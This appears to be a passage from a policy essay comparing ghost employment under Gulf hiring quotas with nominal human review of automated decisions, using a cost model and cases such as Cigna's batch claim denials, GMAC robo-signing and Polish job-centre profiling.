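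Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Khalil reports that violations fell by 358, or 34.5 percent, in 2025, which implies a drop from roughly 1,040 to 680. If the ministry counted these the same way as the 405 cases, it found about 275 in the second half of 2025, and the 377 found in the first half of 2026 were an increase of more than a third. But Khalil's article refers to companies in one place and violations in another, so the two series may not match. Even if the counts are comparable, a fall could mean that fewer firms were cheating, that inspectors were looking less hard, or that firms had got better at hiding it.

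To get a better estimate of how common nominal employment is, the ministry would need to take a random sample of registered Emirati jobs and check each one at the workplace. Inspectors who follow tips and suspicious records will probably catch more offenders per visit, but they can't use those results to estimate how common the offence is. The ministry's figure of about 95 percent compliance with the hiring targets has a related weakness, because undetected nominal employees help firms count as compliant.

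### Wage thresholds and waiting periods

Wage thresholds make it more expensive to keep a citizen on the payroll. The Saudi threshold of SAR 3,000 raised recorded pay, but firms responded by registering people at wages just above it. Basahal and colleagues report that the government later raised the threshold to SAR 4,000.

The UAE raised its minimum salary for Emiratis in private firms from AED 4,000 to AED 5,000 and then, on 1 January 2026, to AED 6,000 (about $1,630). According to EY's *UAE raises minimum salary for Emirati employees in the private sector* (2026), employers had until 30 June to bring existing staff up to the new level. Since 1 July, an Emirati who earns less does not count towards the quota, and the employer cannot get new work permits until it corrects the salary. By late July, brokers were offering paper contracts at exactly AED 6,000.

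A higher salary threshold has mixed effects on cheating. A firm that really has to pay AED 6,000 may want some work in return, especially if the job needs little training or supervision. But a higher salary also makes a job with no duties more attractive to the citizen, and the firm could bring its real cost below the payroll figure by agreeing in advance that the employee will return part of the money in cash.

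The Saudi ministry also tied a firm's credit to how long a recruit stayed. Under the original rules, as Basahal and colleagues describe them, a Saudi had to work for a firm for 13 weeks before counting towards its score. After 2014, each new employee instead earned the firm about 3.84 percent of a credit a week, up to a full credit after 26 weeks. An employee who left after 13 weeks would have earned the firm only half a credit.

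This made very short-term hiring less useful, but it was mainly a concession to employers. Many firms had closed under the first version of Nitaqat, and the ministry wanted to help the rest build up their scores sooner. A firm's credit for an employee who left also ran down gradually. In 2019 the ministry ended the gradual calculation for compliant firms, so hiring or losing a Saudi affected their scores at once.

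Neither waiting period tested whether the registered employees worked. A person who stays at home can remain registered for 26 weeks as easily as for one. Similarly, a reviewer who must spend a minimum time on each AI decision could leave the file open without reading it. The longer waiting period did require the firm to keep up the pretence, and perhaps keep paying the salary, for half a year before it earned full credit.

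Hertog expected later versions of Nitaqat to take wages into account as well as headcount. The ministry proposed such a scheme, balanced Nitaqat, but abandoned it. It would have graded firms on five factors, including their Saudi employees' pay and length of service. This would have given employers a reason to pay more than the minimum salary, and it might have spread out the cluster of salaries at SAR 3,000. But the scores would still have come from registers, so a ghost employee with a good salary and years of service on record would have raised a firm's score.

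### Wage records and inspections

Both governments have tried to make the register harder to falsify by comparing it with other records. Saudi Arabia introduced a Wage Protection System, which requires firms to disclose the wages they pay. It began with the largest companies in 2013 and 2014 and expanded to smaller ones from 2017.

Between 2013 and 2018, the share of Saudis earning SAR 3,000 to 3,500 fell by 11 percentage points at large firms, the biggest drop of any size class, and barely changed at small firms. This pattern fits the order in which the system was rolled out, and Abou Daher suggests that the system may have discouraged firms from misreporting salaries. Large employers may also have become willing to pay Saudis more. Such a system is better suited to finding under-reported pay than ghost employment, because a firm that transfers SAR 3,000 every month to someone who stays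 at home has accurate wage records.

The UAE has a system of the same name. EY advises employers to pay the new minimum salary through it and to update the salary with the pension authority. A firm that records AED 6,000 on the contract but pays less now risks a mismatch between its contracts, payments and pension contributions. These records help enforce the "real wage" part of the ministry's test fairly well, but they provide much less evidence of work and subordination.

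For those, investigators have to look at the job itself. Rashid Al Hafeiti, whom Al Hammadi quotes, says that investigators check whether the employee comes to the workplace and what tasks they perform. The ministry says it found the 405 cases in 2025 through field inspections and digital monitoring. It does not say how many came from each, so we can't tell whether digital monitoring could have worked without the inspections.

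### Fines, subsidies and hotlines

A firm in the UAE that hires a citizen in name only faces a fine of AED 20,000 to AED 100,000 per case, and the ministry can refer serious cases to prosecutors. In 2024 it referred a company that had tried to meet its targets by appointing 113 citizens to fictitious posts. The Abu Dhabi Misdemeanor Court fined the company AED 10 million (about $2.7 million), Aletihad reports. That is roughly AED 88,500 per post, near the top of the range.

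The ministry also stops Nafis payments and recovers benefits the firm has already received. Recovery matters because subsidies can make a nominal employee cheap or even profitable. When Hertog was writing, Saudi Arabia offered its best-rated firms up to SAR 4,000 a month for each new Saudi employee, for up to four years. Many companies did not apply because they found the process too complicated.

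Taking back the money after a conviction removes the profit only in cases inspectors detect. It also does nothing about firms that employ real people but spend the money on something else. Policymakers told Basahal and colleagues that Saudi firms had often used subsidies meant for training to offset higher wages.

Inspectors can't visit every workplace regularly, so the ministry asks the public to report suspected cases through call centres, its website and an app. Labour hotlines work best when an employee has a grievance. A worker whose employer withholds wages, for example, has a reason to call and probably has messages or bank records as evidence.

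Nominal employees usually have no such grievance. They are paid for little or no work, and the firm fills a quota place without training or managing anyone. The arrangement harms taxpayers who fund the subsidies, citizens who want a real job, and competitors who hire honestly. They have good reason to complain, but most don't know about it.

Employees who report their own false employment would lose their income and might also face legal trouble. Al Hammadi warns that everyone who took part in arranging the false employment is liable, and Al Amir reports that the ministry has taken legal action against other parties as well as companies. The threat of punishment may persuade some citizens to refuse an offer, but it gives those who have accepted another reason to keep quiet, because they would have to confess to their own part in the scheme.

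Reports to a hotline are therefore more likely to come from a colleague, or from a jobseeker who turned a broker down. The employee may still report the deal if it breaks down, for example because the firm stops paying. A careful firm would try to prevent this by keeping the employee content, and official counts probably under-represent such arrangements.

### Charging for foreign workers

Hertog was sceptical that monitoring by governments could stop the evasion, because firms would find ways around a quota as long as foreign labour was plentiful and much cheaper. Hertog preferred to narrow the gap in cost and rights between foreign and national workers, partly through a levy that firms pay for each foreign worker.

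A flat levy on each foreign worker gives firms no reason to hire citizens in name only. If a company with 50 foreign workers registers ten citizens who do nothing, it still owes 50 fees, plus whatever it pays the ten. It can reduce the levy only by employing fewer foreigners or hiding some of them. Hertog thinks quotas have probably increased the number of foreigners who work off the books, and a levy gives firms a similar incentive to hide workers.

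Bahrain went furthest with this approach. Its reform, which began in 2007, was supposed to abolish quotas and make up the difference in cost through fees. The government first re-registered every foreign employee under a new regulator with more inspectors, so it had a better idea of whom it was charging for. It planned to charge BD600 for a two-year work visa plus BD75 a month, but settled for BD200 and BD10 after businesses protested.

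Spread over two years, the planned fees came to BD100 a month for each worker, and the fees Bahrain adopted came to about BD18 (roughly $49). Bahrainis earned BD200 to BD400 a month more than foreigners, without adjusting for job type or qualifications. The planned fees would have covered a quarter to a half of that gap, but the adopted fees covered less than a tenth. Employers may also have passed some of the cost on to foreign workers through lower wages.

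More Bahrainis took private jobs in 2008 and 2009, after two years of stagnation. The monthly levy may explain only part of the increase, because the government had also made it easier for foreigners to change employers. The government suspended the levy in 2011 to help businesses during the political unrest, and only partly restored it in 2013, with a discount for small employers. It never introduced the planned increases, and it kept the quotas at a lower level.

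Oman charged a 7 percent levy on foreign workers' wages and used it to train citizens. The number of Omanis in private jobs rose by 138 percent between 2003 and 2010. Hertog thinks the levy and greater freedom for foreigners to change jobs probably contributed. This growth stopped in 2011, when the government created 35,000 public jobs and sharply raised the minimum wage for Omanis.

Saudi Arabia added a levy to its quotas, charging firms SAR 200 a month for each foreign employee above the number of Saudi employees. The levy slightly rewarded nominal hiring, because every registered Saudi exempted one foreigner from the fee, but saving SAR 200 would not justify paying a ghost employee SAR 3,000. The fee was also too small to make real Saudi workers competitive, because the wage gap could be SAR 3,000 or more. Hertog still considered it a useful precedent because the government had imposed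 it over the objections of business. The higher charges of 2017 to 2019 coincided with a large fall in foreign employment but hardly any change in Saudi employment.

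## When does paper compliance pay, and does the Gulf pattern carry over to AI?

A firm bound by a human-in-the-loop rule can review cases properly, pretend to review them, or openly ignore the rule. Severe penalties for ignoring the rule push firms to comply in some form, but don't give them a reason to review cases properly rather than pretend to. Some Saudi firms responded to similar penalties by registering citizens who did no work. Whether a firm reviews cases properly or pretends to depends on how much pretending saves and how much it is likely to cost.

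### The firm's choice

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder. Suppose an offence brings in income Y, and a court convicts the offender with probability p and imposes a punishment worth f. The offender's expected utility is then

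pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is the utility of a given income. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − pf, so the offence pays when Y is greater than pf.

Human review needs two more terms, because skipping it can lead to lawsuits and to mistakes that cost the firm money. Paper compliance pays when

S > pF + L + V

- S is the saving per case, or the cost of a real review minus the cost of a nominal one.
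- p is the probability that the regulator detects a given nominal review and can prove it.
- F is the penalty for each one the regulator proves.
- L is the expected liability per case, meaning the extra compensation and legal costs the firm will pay, on average, because it did not review properly.
- V is the value to the firm of the errors that real review would have caught, apart from anything already counted in L. A lender, for example, loses money when its software approves a borrower who can't repay.

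*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a way to think about V. In its model, checking an AI system's draft is worthwhile only if the draft's chance of containing an error is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error, R is the time needed to fix it, and c is the time somebody loses later if nobody finds it. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 10 hours, the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

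Lijo points out that the person harmed by an undetected error is often not the one who should have checked. If the firm bears only one of those ten hours, its threshold rises to 10 percent. Checking software that gets 5 percent of cases wrong would then be well worth it for society, but not for the firm.

Firms can also misjudge V by trusting their software too much. In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5 percent. The experiment did not test people, but the same mistaken belief would give a manager a reason to cut review time.

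Minimum-wage law gives some idea of how weak the penalty term can be in practice. *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage* (Stansbury, 2025) compares what firms save by underpaying workers with what they pay if caught. A typical US firm saves money by complying only if it expects at least a 47 to 83 percent chance that the Department of Labor will detect a violation. This implies that a firm pays only about $1.20 to $2.10, including back wages, for each dollar it withheld when it is caught. The actual chance of being caught is far lower. According to MIT Sloan, Stansbury puts it at around 1.4 percent a year even in fast food, which inspectors often target.

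The inequality shows when paper compliance is profitable, but not every firm will choose it even then. Becker included willingness to commit an illegal act among the factors that determine how many offences a person commits, and some managers will pay for real review because the law requires it.

### A ghost employee in the Gulf

Under the original 6 percent quota for its size, a Saudi construction firm with 50 employees would need three Saudis to employ 47 foreigners, or about 16 foreigners for each Saudi. If the three did no work and each drew SAR 3,000 a month, the salary at which a Saudi counted in full toward the quota from 2013, they would cost the firm SAR 9,000 a month, or about SAR 191 for each foreign worker.

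That is a small price for keeping a workforce, and slightly less than the original monthly levy on each foreign worker. Lopesciolo and colleagues report that this levy had risen from SAR 200 to SAR 800 by January 2020.

A ghost employee is therefore much cheaper than losing the foreign staff, but may not be cheaper than a real employee, because both draw a salary. Suppose a firm can pay somebody SAR 3,000 a month to stay at home, or spend SAR 4,500 a month on a real recruit's pay, training and supervision. If the recruit's work is worth more than SAR 1,500 a month to the firm, the real recruit is cheaper overall.

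So ghost employment makes sense mainly for firms that expect very little useful work from a recruit or can avoid paying the recorded salary. Lopesciolo and colleagues mention registered workers who did no work and were paid less than the official minimum. Some firms even used people's national ID numbers without their knowledge, and presumably paid them nothing.

### A million automated decisions

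In a hypothetical example, a company's software makes one million decisions a year, and the law requires a person to review each one. A real review takes ten minutes and a nominal one takes ten seconds. Reviewers cost $60 an hour, or $1 a minute.

Real review costs $10 a case, or $10 million a year, and takes about 167,000 hours, full-time work for roughly 90 people. Nominal review costs about 17 cents a case and takes fewer than 2,800 hours, so two people could do it. Nominal review saves the company about $9.83 a case, or $9.8 million a year.

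Suppose the penalty is $500 for each nominal review, the amount CDF Labor Law gives for a violation of California's new law. If we leave aside L and V for now, the regulator would need to detect about 2 percent of nominal reviews (9.83/500) to remove the saving.

This seems achievable, since two full-time inspectors could re-examine 20,000 cases a year at ten minutes each. But re-examining a case mainly shows whether the decision was right. The inspectors would need other evidence to tell whether the reviewer had read the file.

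The result also depends heavily on how the law counts violations:

| Penalty rule | Most the company could owe for a year | Detection needed to remove the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for each nominal review | $500 million | About 2% |
| $500 for each, capped at $5 million in total | $5 million | Even 100% is not enough |
| $500 once per company | $500 | Even 100% is not enough |
| $500 for each, with a right to cure | Nothing if it corrects the practice after a notice | Even 100% is not enough before the notice; about 2% after it |

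If penalties are capped below $9.8 million, the company still profits even if the regulator proves every violation. If the law counts one violation per company, the penalty is about one twenty-thousandth of the saving. That penalty might still deter a small employer with a few dozen decisions a year, which would save only a few hundred dollars by cheating.

Colorado has adopted a right to cure, which lets a company avoid the penalty by correcting a violation after the regulator points it out. The cheapest plan under such a rule is to use nominal review until a notice arrives. If the chance of a notice is 10 percent a year, the company can expect to continue for about ten years and save $98 million without paying a fine. It risks a fine only after the notice, and only if the regulator checks again.

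Detection may also come all at once. An investigator who obtained the company's internal messages might be able to prove that all one million reviews were nominal, which would bring a $500 million penalty. In the simple model, a 2 percent chance of such an investigation each year deters cheating as well as catching 2 percent of cases does. If investigations were as rare as Stansbury estimates they are in fast food, the expected penalty would be $7 million, and cheating would still be profitable.

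However, a company worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, so a $500 million fine would deter it only if the annual chance of an investigation were nearly 10 percent. Raising the fine would make no difference. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment, although he found that none of the prominent theories explained why. If that view is right, frequent checks with moderate fines would probably work better than an enormous fine that hardly anyone expects to pay.

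### Competition and cheaper AI

The example so far has assumed that the company has no competitors. Suppose its software costs $1 per decision, bringing the total with real review to $11. A competitor that uses nominal review pays $1.17 per decision and can charge customers much less. MIT Sloan quotes Stansbury's warning of "a race to the bottom" under minimum-wage law, in which firms that would like to comply are at a disadvantage against firms that don't.

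If the software's price then falls to 10 cents, the honest company pays $10.10 per decision and its competitor pays 27 cents. The saving from nominal review is still $9.83, because cheaper software doesn't make a person read faster. But the honest company's costs rise from about nine times its competitor's to about 38 times. Cheaper software also makes it worthwhile to automate decisions that firms would otherwise have left to staff or not made at all, which increases the number of reviews the law requires.

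*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but verifying the result can only get so cheap because it takes human time. As the gap between the two costs widens, it becomes rational for each firm to use unverified systems, even though the resulting errors harm others. The argument is theoretical and assumes that verification stays expensive. Firms could lower the cost of real review by using AI to help their reviewers work faster, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this can produce false confidence, because the AI doing the checking may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

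The cost gap is already very large for some expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 for a total of $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem attempted. Without AI, a world expert would typically need about a day or less per problem. Even at the $60 an hour in the example above, an eight-hour day costs $480, around 200 times as much.

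These were well-defined calculations that used known techniques. Longer and less structured tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on end-to-end physics research, the same model at its highest setting averaged about $27 per task. That is still less than the cost of half an hour of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour.

An expert checking one of these physics answers might need almost as long as they would to solve the problem, and might not improve the result. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and the model turned out to be right. In the inequality, better AI can make V smaller while S stays high.

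Better AI also makes it harder to motivate reviewers to read carefully. Suppose a firm pays its reviewers a bonus whenever the final answer is correct, and a reviewer would want $5 for the effort of reading a case properly. If the software is wrong one time in ten, reading changes the outcome only that often, so the bonus must be at least $50 to be worth the effort. If the software is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $500, and the firm will pay it in nearly every case because nearly every answer is correct anyway.

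Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when reviewers' pay depends linearly on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort rises as the software makes fewer errors, in inverse proportion to its error rate. More complicated formulas can slow the increase, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, not professional pride or fear of blame.

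A firm could avoid the problem by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and paying a bonus for catching them, as Yin and colleagues propose. The firm would then control how often careful reading earns a bonus, however good the software became. But a firm that is happy with signatures instead of real review has no reason to do this.

Knowledge at Wharton, summarising earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, notes that organisations facing these costs "either overpay for supervision or quietly lose it". They might also choose less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or stop using human reviewers. A human-in-the-loop rule explicitly forbids removing the reviewers, so the closest substitute that looks legal is to keep them in name only.

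### What carries over from the quotas

Gulf quotas and human-in-the-loop rules both require firms to pay for people they would rather not use. In Saudi Arabia, nationals earned nearly twice as much as foreigners in the same occupation. In the hypothetical AI example, a real review costs 60 times as much as a nominal one.

Both kinds of rule also rely on something easy to count. The Saudi ministry counted registered citizens, and a regulator of AI decisions can count recorded approvals and check that the deployer appointed a reviewer and provided training. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes these procedures as a poor proxy for what the EU's AI Act requires, which is a person able to understand the system and override it. Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject, as the head of a compliance consultancy, but the point seems right. A training certificate shows only that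 somebody attended a course, much as an insurance record shows only that somebody has an employer.

The Saudi ministry got its visa and insurance records from other parts of the government. An AI regulator may lack this advantage, because it will usually have to rely on a company's own records to learn how the company reviews its decisions.

The Gulf experience therefore gives good reason to expect paper compliance with human-in-the-loop rules. We can't infer from it how much to expect, partly because nobody has a reliable estimate of how common ghost employment was, and partly because the two situations differ in ways that change firms' incentives.

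### Where the comparison breaks down

Human review is more vulnerable to paper compliance than the Gulf quotas were, because the savings work differently. A Gulf firm that hires a ghost employee usually still pays a salary, and it loses the work a real employee would have done. In the hypothetical example, a firm that switches to nominal review saves more than 98 percent of the cost of reviewing. The cost of real review also recurs with every case, whereas part of the cost of hiring Saudi women was a one-off.

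Attention is also harder to observe than employment. An inspector can see that a registered worker is missing from a building site, but a reviewer who approves cases without scrutinising them is still at their desk and logged in. Governments can even check employment without visiting the firm. Lopesciolo and colleagues report that comparing Saudi insurance records with the national labour force survey showed that a significant percentage of the women on the books were not real workers. They also cite research on women's careers which suggests that ghost employment did not get worse under Nitaqat, so the size of the problem remains unclear. Governments can't check attention in the same way, because no household survey asks people how carefully they read loan applications at work.

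Computer logs partly make up for this. They can show that a reviewer approved a 40-page file in four seconds, which is strong evidence that the review was nominal. They are much less useful for catching a reviewer who keeps each file open for ten minutes while thinking about something else. Overall, this difference lowers p and favours the firm that cheats.

The people affected by a decision have more reason to complain than anyone involved in ghost employment. A worker who loses a job because of a software error knows about the loss and may be angry enough to sue. Such complaints and lawsuits can raise the chance of detection and the firm's expected liability, which helps human-in-the-loop rules survive.

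Relying on complaints may not help as much as one would hope. A dismissed worker can't see that somebody spent only ten seconds approving the dismissal. BusinessLIVE's *US worker protections don’t translate into reality on the ground* (2021), an opinion piece about labour law, points out that underpaid workers often don't know that their employer has broken the law, and that those who do may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. MIT Sloan likewise describes enforcement started by workers as infrequent in minimum-wage cases. Someone who benefits from an error, such as an applicant who gets a loan they should have been denied, won't complain.

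To see how much complaints could achieve, suppose the software in the hypothetical example wrongly harms 1 percent of people, or 10,000 a year, and real review would have caught all these errors. If 2 percent of those people sue and win, the company faces 200 successful claims. Each would have to cost it about $49,000 to cancel the saving from nominal review. A cost that high is plausible for a lost job but much less so for a refused credit card. Even a few complaints would be valuable, though, if they led to an investigation of the company's whole review process.

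Overloaded reviewers, unlike ghost employees, also gain little from keeping the firm's secret. They work full shifts, approve case after case without time to read them, and may take the blame when one goes wrong. If a company cuts its review team from 90 people to two, it also creates 88 former employees who know how long a proper review takes. Regulators could raise p considerably by protecting and rewarding these witnesses.

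But some reviewers do gain from nominal review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review in which a reviewer can let an AI system write the report. As the AI improves, less conscientious people who would once have turned down the work begin to accept it and make little effort, so the pool of willing reviewers grows and average effort falls. The same could happen with reviewers who work from home and receive a fixed fee per case. They would have as much reason as a ghost employee to keep quiet, and the firm might not know what they were doing. Reviewers are therefore more promising witnesses when managers impose the haste than when they choose it themselves.

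Real review sometimes benefits the firm, especially when the software makes expensive mistakes. A firm that bears the cost of those mistakes will want to catch them even if no law requires it. Employees hired to meet a quota can be useful too, but the quota requires a fixed number of them whether or not they are. Nominal review is therefore less attractive than the Gulf example would suggest.

That interest rarely extends to reviewing every case. With the figures in Lijo's example, a firm that checked 352 drafts and found no errors could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below the level at which checking pays. The checks would take about 59 hours at ten minutes each. The firm would then have good commercial reasons to stop, even if the law required it to review a million more.

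The firm also has more reason to catch some errors than others. A bank that wrongly approves a loan may lose the whole amount, while one that wrongly refuses a loan loses only the profit it would have made. The bank therefore has a strong reason to pay for careful review of the loans its software approves, but much less reason to review the applications it rejects.

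## How has human review of automated decisions been reduced to a signature?

A health insurer has much the same incentives as a bank that reviews loan applications. It loses money when it wrongly pays a claim, but keeps the money when it wrongly refuses one, unless the patient objects. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, signed refusals in bulk, in one of the best-documented cases where review appears to have been nominal.

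### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two US news organisations, described a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") used by the health insurer Cigna. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses, and software compared the codes on each claim with the list and flagged claims that didn't match. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, then signed the denials electronically in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

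According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. Former Cigna doctors said they worked without patients' files and that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

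Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told the reporters that insurers usually had a nurse and then a doctor look at a claim before refusing it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so for cheap tests it cost less to pay the bill. The requirement for a doctor's review had therefore been protecting patients with small claims by making those claims too expensive to refuse, an effect lawmakers may not have planned.

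PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had previously paid for without any review. It added the test after company officials estimated that the system would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $300, reviewing those claims would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving.

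Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. For the nerve test, that would mean about 890 appeals a year, and the company would keep most of the saving even if it lost them all. In the inequality for paper compliance, V can be negative for an insurer in this position because some of the errors a careful doctor would catch save the insurer money.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, did appeal. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Dopke had signed van Terheyden's denial letter, but only internal records and interviews with former employees revealed how she had probably come to do so.

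Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for correctly coded claims, and that nobody goes without care because the reviews happen after treatment. Muney defended the list by saying it simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. That may be true of most of them, but a list of codes cannot show which patients' circumstances justify an exception, and the doctors who might have noticed those patients had no file to look at.

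### Health insurers in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button".

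Drozd also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He found that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves. At this stage of a lawsuit, however, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Drozd therefore ruled that review as the patients describe it would break the law, but he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors worked that way.

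Cigna argued that federal law on employee benefits overrides the California rule. Drozd disagreed, partly because he thought mandatory professional review would probably lead insurers to pay more claims. Muney had described the same effect from the insurer's side.

The ruling also shows how hard it is for patients to know what happened to their claims. Three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, could not pursue their objections to PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, received a denial letter in 2018 that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned what it was from the ProPublica article five years later. The judge dismissed his state-law claim, which Cigna had argued was too late, but let his federal claim go ahead.

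In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna states that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate but doesn't offer another. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The court may not settle these questions soon. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, but the judge had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The two sides proposed to exchange arguments on that question until March 2027. The existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

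ProPublica reports that the chair of a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents and pointed out that patients in its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance and won about 80 percent of those appeals. The figures don't cover PxDx, which deals with treatment that has already taken place, and patients are probably more likely to appeal when they are still waiting for care. Becker's *7 recent payer fines from states* (2026) reports that Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 in March 2026 over a different automated practice called downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed.

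UnitedHealth faces a comparable lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that the company used the program to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted. If so, employees who disagreed with the program more than occasionally would have missed their target.

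The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary responsible for the program, denied that the program makes coverage determinations. UnitedHealth wanted the court to consider first only whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, but a judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Two months later, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for the class-action stage, so the court has not yet made a finding on who actually made the coverage decisions.

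The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, is also investigating UnitedHealth (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). In November the company published an audit that found minor problems with how its insurance arm develops medical policies. But the audit did not evaluate how the company applies those policies (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*). An insurer with excellent written criteria could still employ doctors who never open a file.

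### Ten thousand documents a month

Bulk signing is older than AI. In roughly half of US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. Before 2010, the lender usually supported its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claimed personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan signed these for GMAC Mortgage, which managed home loans. He testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute in a normal working month. He had not checked much of what he swore to, and he signed without a notary present, although the affidavits stated otherwise.

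Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer in Maine, obtained some of this testimony in June 2010 while defending a homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury. The affidavit looked valid, so Cox could learn how GMAC produced it only by questioning Stephan under oath. That September, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures.

Signatures like Stephan's were nominal even when the borrower did owe the money. GMAC's parent company described the defects as procedural and said it had found no evidence of wrongful foreclosures. Federal banking regulators partly supported this in 2011, after examining about 2,800 files from 14 companies. They reported that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, but that a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead.

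The companies had saved the wages of the staff needed to check the files properly. In February 2012 the five largest agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses. Many people who had lost their homes received roughly $1,500 each. The settlement required signers to base affidavits on their own review of the records, and it banned volume bonuses that encouraged undue haste. Regulators evidently concluded that telling employees to read what they signed would not be enough if their pay still depended on speed.

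### Reviewers who could disagree but rarely did

Poland gave its reviewers more authority. From 2014, its labour ministry sorted unemployed people into three categories, aiming to match support to their needs and spend its limited budget better. Clerks at job centres interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions into a computer, which chose the category. The category determined what help the person could get, and people in the third received very little. Clerks could change the category if they thought the computer had got it wrong.

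Clerks disagreed with the computer in 0.58 percent of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon's explanations included a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. That belief is close to automation bias. Agreeing was quicker and safer for clerks, so no rule against disagreeing was needed.

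The override rate could understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who wanted a different result could steer the interview towards different answers and leave no override on record. The computer may also have usually been right, but it is hard to believe that such a crude system, using 24 questions, put more than 99 percent of people in the right category.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because the government had used a regulation instead of a statute to specify what personal data it collected. Clerks hardly ever changed a category, but that did not decide the case. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

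Managers at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse could cancel the software's warnings, but there is no figure for how often they did, which we would need along with what they looked at before deciding to judge whether they used that power. Amazon had little reason to publish such records because it had no legal duty to have a person review the warnings. The managers' power to override was probably real if they cancelled one warning in five, but if they cancelled one in 170, as in Poland, dismissals were close to automatic in practice, even though managers could have stopped the warnings.

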